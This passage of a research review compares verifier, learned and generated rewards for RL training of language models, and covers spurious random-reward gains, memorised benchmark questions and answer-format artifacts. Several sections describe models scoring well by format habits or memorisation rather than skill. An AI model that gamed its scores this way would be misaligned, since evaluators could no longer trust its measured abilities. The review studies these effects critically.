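These two figures are rough, because the percentages imply only about 35 mathematics items and 42 instruction items. But nearly a quarter of the items in each group were not passed by any of the 50 reward models. Programs can often check both kinds of task, so hand-written rewards seem most useful where reward models are weakest. The test is weaker evidence about truly new subjects, because developers know this benchmark and probably train on data that cover all its categories.

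A reward model's speciality also poorly predicts the effects of training on it. Feng and colleagues used Seed-X, a reward model for translation, as the only reward in training on a mixture of tasks. A Llama policy's BLEU score on WMT24, a translation benchmark, fell from 26 to zero. A Qwen policy's BLEU score rose by about 3 points, and its accuracy on MATH rose from 19.8% to 72.6%, compared with 53.8% when the reward was an answer check. Seed-X is very unlikely to assess mathematics better than an answer check does, so much of the rise probably comes from the habit, mentioned earlier, of putting every answer in MATH's format.

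### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Yin and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison so far. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, in runs of 60 steps on 5,000 prompts each. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) without a KL penalty. PPO compares each answer's reward with a second network's prediction of it, rather than with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

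The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly about science and engineering) or ordinary chat requests. Only 4.4% of the chat requests concerned mathematics or statistics. The reward came from a verifier or from the reward model Skywork-V2-8B, but the verifier couldn't score chat.

All scores in the table are percentages. Minerva is a set of quantitative science problems, and MBPP tests short Python programs. The AIME score is the average over the exams from 2024 to 2026. The AlpacaEval 2 score is the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

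| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | Minerva | AIME | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 35.7 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 47.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 47.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 49.3 | 12.1 | 62.2 | 35.1 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 50.7 | 11.4 | 56.1 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 48.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 |

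Training on chat with a reward model improved MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. The 0.6-point difference could easily be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Transfer from mathematics to chat was much weaker. The policy trained on mathematics won half as many comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 as the one trained on chat.

Replacing only the reward isolates its contribution to this gap. On mathematics prompts, the reward model added just 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly lowered most other scores. On web prompts, it added 12.7 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that answers to competition problems can differ in little besides the result. A reward model can give higher scores to tactful or well-organised answers, but training on it teaches those qualities only if they matter for the prompts used.

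The verifier's advantages on AIME and MBPP are less certain than they look. When the experiment started from Qwen3-8B-Base, chat training with the reward model scored 15.7% on AIME, compared with 13.5% for mathematics training with the verifier. On MBPP, the two 4B policies scored almost the same after two-thirds of the training (61.1% and 60.9%), and chat training with a smaller Skywork reward model ended at 61.4%.

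### Combining the two rewards

A single learned reward model can be used to train on both mathematics and chat. Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics prompts with chat prompts and scored all the responses with the reward model. The MATH500 score stayed at 78.6%, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.3% to 54.0%.

They then scored the mathematics half with the verifier instead, dividing the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the two scales closer together. MATH500 rose to 81.0% and AIME from 12.9% to 14.1%, but AlpacaEval 2 fell to 46.5%. The gain in mathematics may be due to chance, because when they repeated with another seed the run that used only the reward model, it scored 80.6% on MATH500 and 14.4% on AIME. The loss on AlpacaEval 2 looks more real, because both seeds of that run scored above 52%.

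Training first on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model gave the best mathematics result, 83.2% on MATH500, compared with 80.4% in the reverse order. However, both sequences used twice as much training as a single run, so neither score can be fairly compared with the 79.8% in the table.

Training order had an unclear effect on conversation. Going back to mathematics after chat lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2% to 52.2%, but results on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, barely changed. AlpacaEval 2 also seems to vary a lot between runs and checkpoints. The chat policy's score rose from 45.1% to 61.2% in the last third of training, and chat runs with two smaller reward models ended at about 54%. This variation is far too small to explain the lead over the verifier, but it makes the exact size of that lead uncertain.

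### How well the result holds up

The advantage in conversation appeared in every replication. With Qwen3-8B-Base, chat training with the reward model scored 63.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and mathematics training with the verifier scored 35.6%. The advantage also remained on Arena-Hard after correcting for length and text formatting.

The main scores came from one judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash rejudge three of the 4B policies, the chat policy's lead over the policy trained on mathematics with a verifier shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval 2, and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. Both judges are language models, and a reward model trained on preferences may favour some of the same responses as they do. Conversation benchmarks therefore give the reward model some advantage, just as MATH500 gives the verifier one. The reward model's strong results outside conversation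 are more surprising.

Mathematics training with a verifier raised Qwen3-4B-Base's AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3% to 29.9%, but much of this apparent transfer to conversation probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. It reached the length limit on 26% of Arena-Hard prompts before the training and 3% afterwards. In a replication with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained for conversation, mathematics training with the verifier raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 35.1%.

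The study also tested only policies with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and 60 steps may be too few for the decline seen in long training to appear. The reward model had been trained on a very large set of human and AI preferences, which isn't counted in the equal training budgets. That data probably included plenty of mathematics and code, so the experiment tests a policy that saw few mathematics prompts, not a reward model that is new to mathematics.

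The most useful missing control is a run with a meaningless reward. Without one, a tie on MATH500 could mean that the reward model and the verifier both guide mathematical reasoning well, or that almost any reward would have produced the same gain.

### Random rewards that raise scores

The second possibility is a serious one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards, some of them deliberately useless. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training (the same benchmark that Yin and colleagues write as MATH500). Its gains were:

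| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote of the starting model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip for each answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. With useless rewards like these, Llama and OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models tested. The other rewards changed Qwen's score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

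Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, and its other answers 28% of the time. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 95%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that change would have added 10 points, about half of the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

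Random rewards raise and lower the probability of each answer equally often, so something else must give training a direction. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, the rule in GRPO that limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than about 20%, clipping blocks further change in that direction but allows change back. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, at 0.4 and 0.6, so the effects roughly balance. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, so it can only hit the lower one, where clipping blocks further decreases but allows increases. On average, clipping therefore raises the probability of tokens the model already favours.

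Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary update contributes at least 17 times as much as clipping. The calculation isn't decisive, because the ordinary update averages to zero under random rewards, while a small bias in one direction can add up. Their experiments are stronger evidence, because turning clipping off often improved results. Shao and colleagues saw no such improvement in their main runs, but they found that runs without clipping varied widely between seeds.

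Chen and colleagues instead connect the gains with the strength of the starting model. If n of G answers are correct, replacing true rewards with coin flips costs the correct answers

n(G − n)/G

in total reward above the group average. With 16 answers, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the loss is also 1.75 when only two are correct, and it always equals everything that true rewards would have given. The formula helps to explain why random rewards disturb a strong model less, but it doesn't explain why they would improve it.

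### Remembered test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the Qwen models had already seen the test problems. When given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems.

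Researchers randomly generated long arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen on some of them. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards gave unstable results with little or no gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. This is good evidence that useless rewards don't teach new skills, but weaker evidence that memory explains the gains on MATH-500, because random arithmetic also differs from competition problems in other ways. For example, writing Python may help less with it.

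Most of the improvement from random rewards was available without training, by removing the chat template. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its official chat template and 72.2% without it. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised the model's score to about 71% and correct rewards raised it to about 78%, only about 6 points above the score without the template.

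Earlier exposure to the test problems may not explain every case. Chen and colleagues found that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs from 65.6% to 76.6%, although they note that the models it was built from also show signs of having seen that benchmark. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an OLMo-2 model with coin-flip rewards on prompts that consisted of an instruction to solve a maths problem followed by random tokens. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. This training could not have taught mathematics, so the model must have become better at using abilities it already had.

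*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memorisation as the explanation and looks for the parts of Qwen models that retrieve the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it unresolved because the experiments used different prompts, clipping and models. The explanations agree that a large gain can come from ability or memory the model had before training, and this matters more for comparing rewards than the exact mechanism.

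### Which comparisons this weakens

The most affected claims are those that a reward works because it raised a Qwen model's score on an old mathematics benchmark. They include many results for majority voting and for rewards based on a model's own confidence. When Shao and colleagues retested a majority-vote method on ten models, it worked consistently on Qwen models but rarely on the others.

A tie between two rewards is also weak evidence that they are equally good. If almost any reward brings out the same hidden ability, a good reward and a poor one can produce equal scores. Large gaps are more trustworthy, because both policies start with the same ability and the same memorised data. The 31-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 in Yin and colleagues' study is therefore much less open to this objection than the tie on MATH500.

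Wu and colleagues also tested the model that Yin and colleagues trained. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-4B-Base completed 21.8% of the problems word for word, and Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0%. On Minerva, the 4B model completed fewer than 1%. Training on chat with the reward model raised its Minerva score by about 12 points, as did training on mathematics with the verifier. Remembered questions therefore don't fully explain the tie, but it could still come from ability the model already had.

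Some details suggest that it did. After one pass through the chat prompts, which took only four training steps, the model's score on MATH500 had already risen from 71.6% to 77.2%. Yin and colleagues report that the gains came from fewer reasoning errors, not better formatting, but they counted endlessly repeated text as a reasoning error. A model that only learned to stop repeating itself would therefore appear to reason better. On AIME 2026, the newest exam they used, the untrained model solved 11 of the 30 problems at least once in 32 attempts. The policy trained on mathematics with a verifier solved nine, and the chat policy solved eight. These differences are too small to show that training removed any abilities, but there is no sign that either reward added new ones.

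A change in answer format can also be mistaken for transfer to new subjects. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) used general multiple-choice questions to test four 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained with verifiers on mathematics. The untrained models mostly wrote "the answer is B", while the trained ones put the letter in a box, where the usual scoring programs look first. The average gain was 22.5 points with those programs, but 4.0 points with a program that read both formats equally well. Formatting therefore accounted for 82% of the gain measured by the usual programs. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe, the share was close to zero.

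This weakens claims that verifiers teach reasoning that carries over to other subjects. It also affects comparisons between rewards if only one of them teaches the expected format. Lyu's check rescores the stored answers and requires no new training, so there is little reason to omit it. DERL's result on new types of ALFWorld task is less vulnerable to this problem because the environment determines whether the agent has finished the task.

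### Hand-picked, learned and generated rewards side by side

Feng and colleagues come closest to comparing all the main kinds of reward. They trained the same policies with different rewards on the same mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. The hand-picked rewards were answer checks for mathematics, unit tests for code, BLEU plus Seed-X for translation, and Skywork-V2-8B for chat. The team's own system, RLAR, chose or wrote a reward tool for each question.

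Four of the benchmarks came from datasets that weren't used in training: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MBPP and WMT24. The table shows their average, with BLEU and GPT-5's rating weighted equally for WMT24. The Skywork critic is a reward model that explains its judgments in writing.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.2 | 19.0 |
| Skywork-V2-8B for everything | 12.5 | 22.9 |
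| Skywork critic for everything | 25.9 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 28.5 | 26.4 |
| Hand-picked for each subject | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| RLAR | 29.5 | 28.5 |

On Qwen, the hand-picked rewards beat every individual reward model, including two that the table leaves out. RLAR scored 1.1 points higher still, but this lead means little because solving one more AIME problem adds 0.8 points to the average. RLAR's lead over the hand-picked rewards is larger on Llama, but the poor GSM8K result of the hand-picked run suggests that something probably went wrong in that run. GPT-5's scores also need caution, because part of the WMT24 score came from GPT-5 itself.

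Skywork-V2-8B performed poorly here, although it succeeded in Yin and colleagues' experiment. When used as the reward for every task, it lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 60.5% to 11.3% but changed its accuracy on MATH by only about 2 points. Again, the reward model didn't enforce GSM8K's answer format, whereas the mathematics tests in Yin and colleagues' study all required a boxed answer. How well the same learned reward seems to generalise can therefore depend on a rule about where to write the answer, which a few lines of hand-written code could have enforced.
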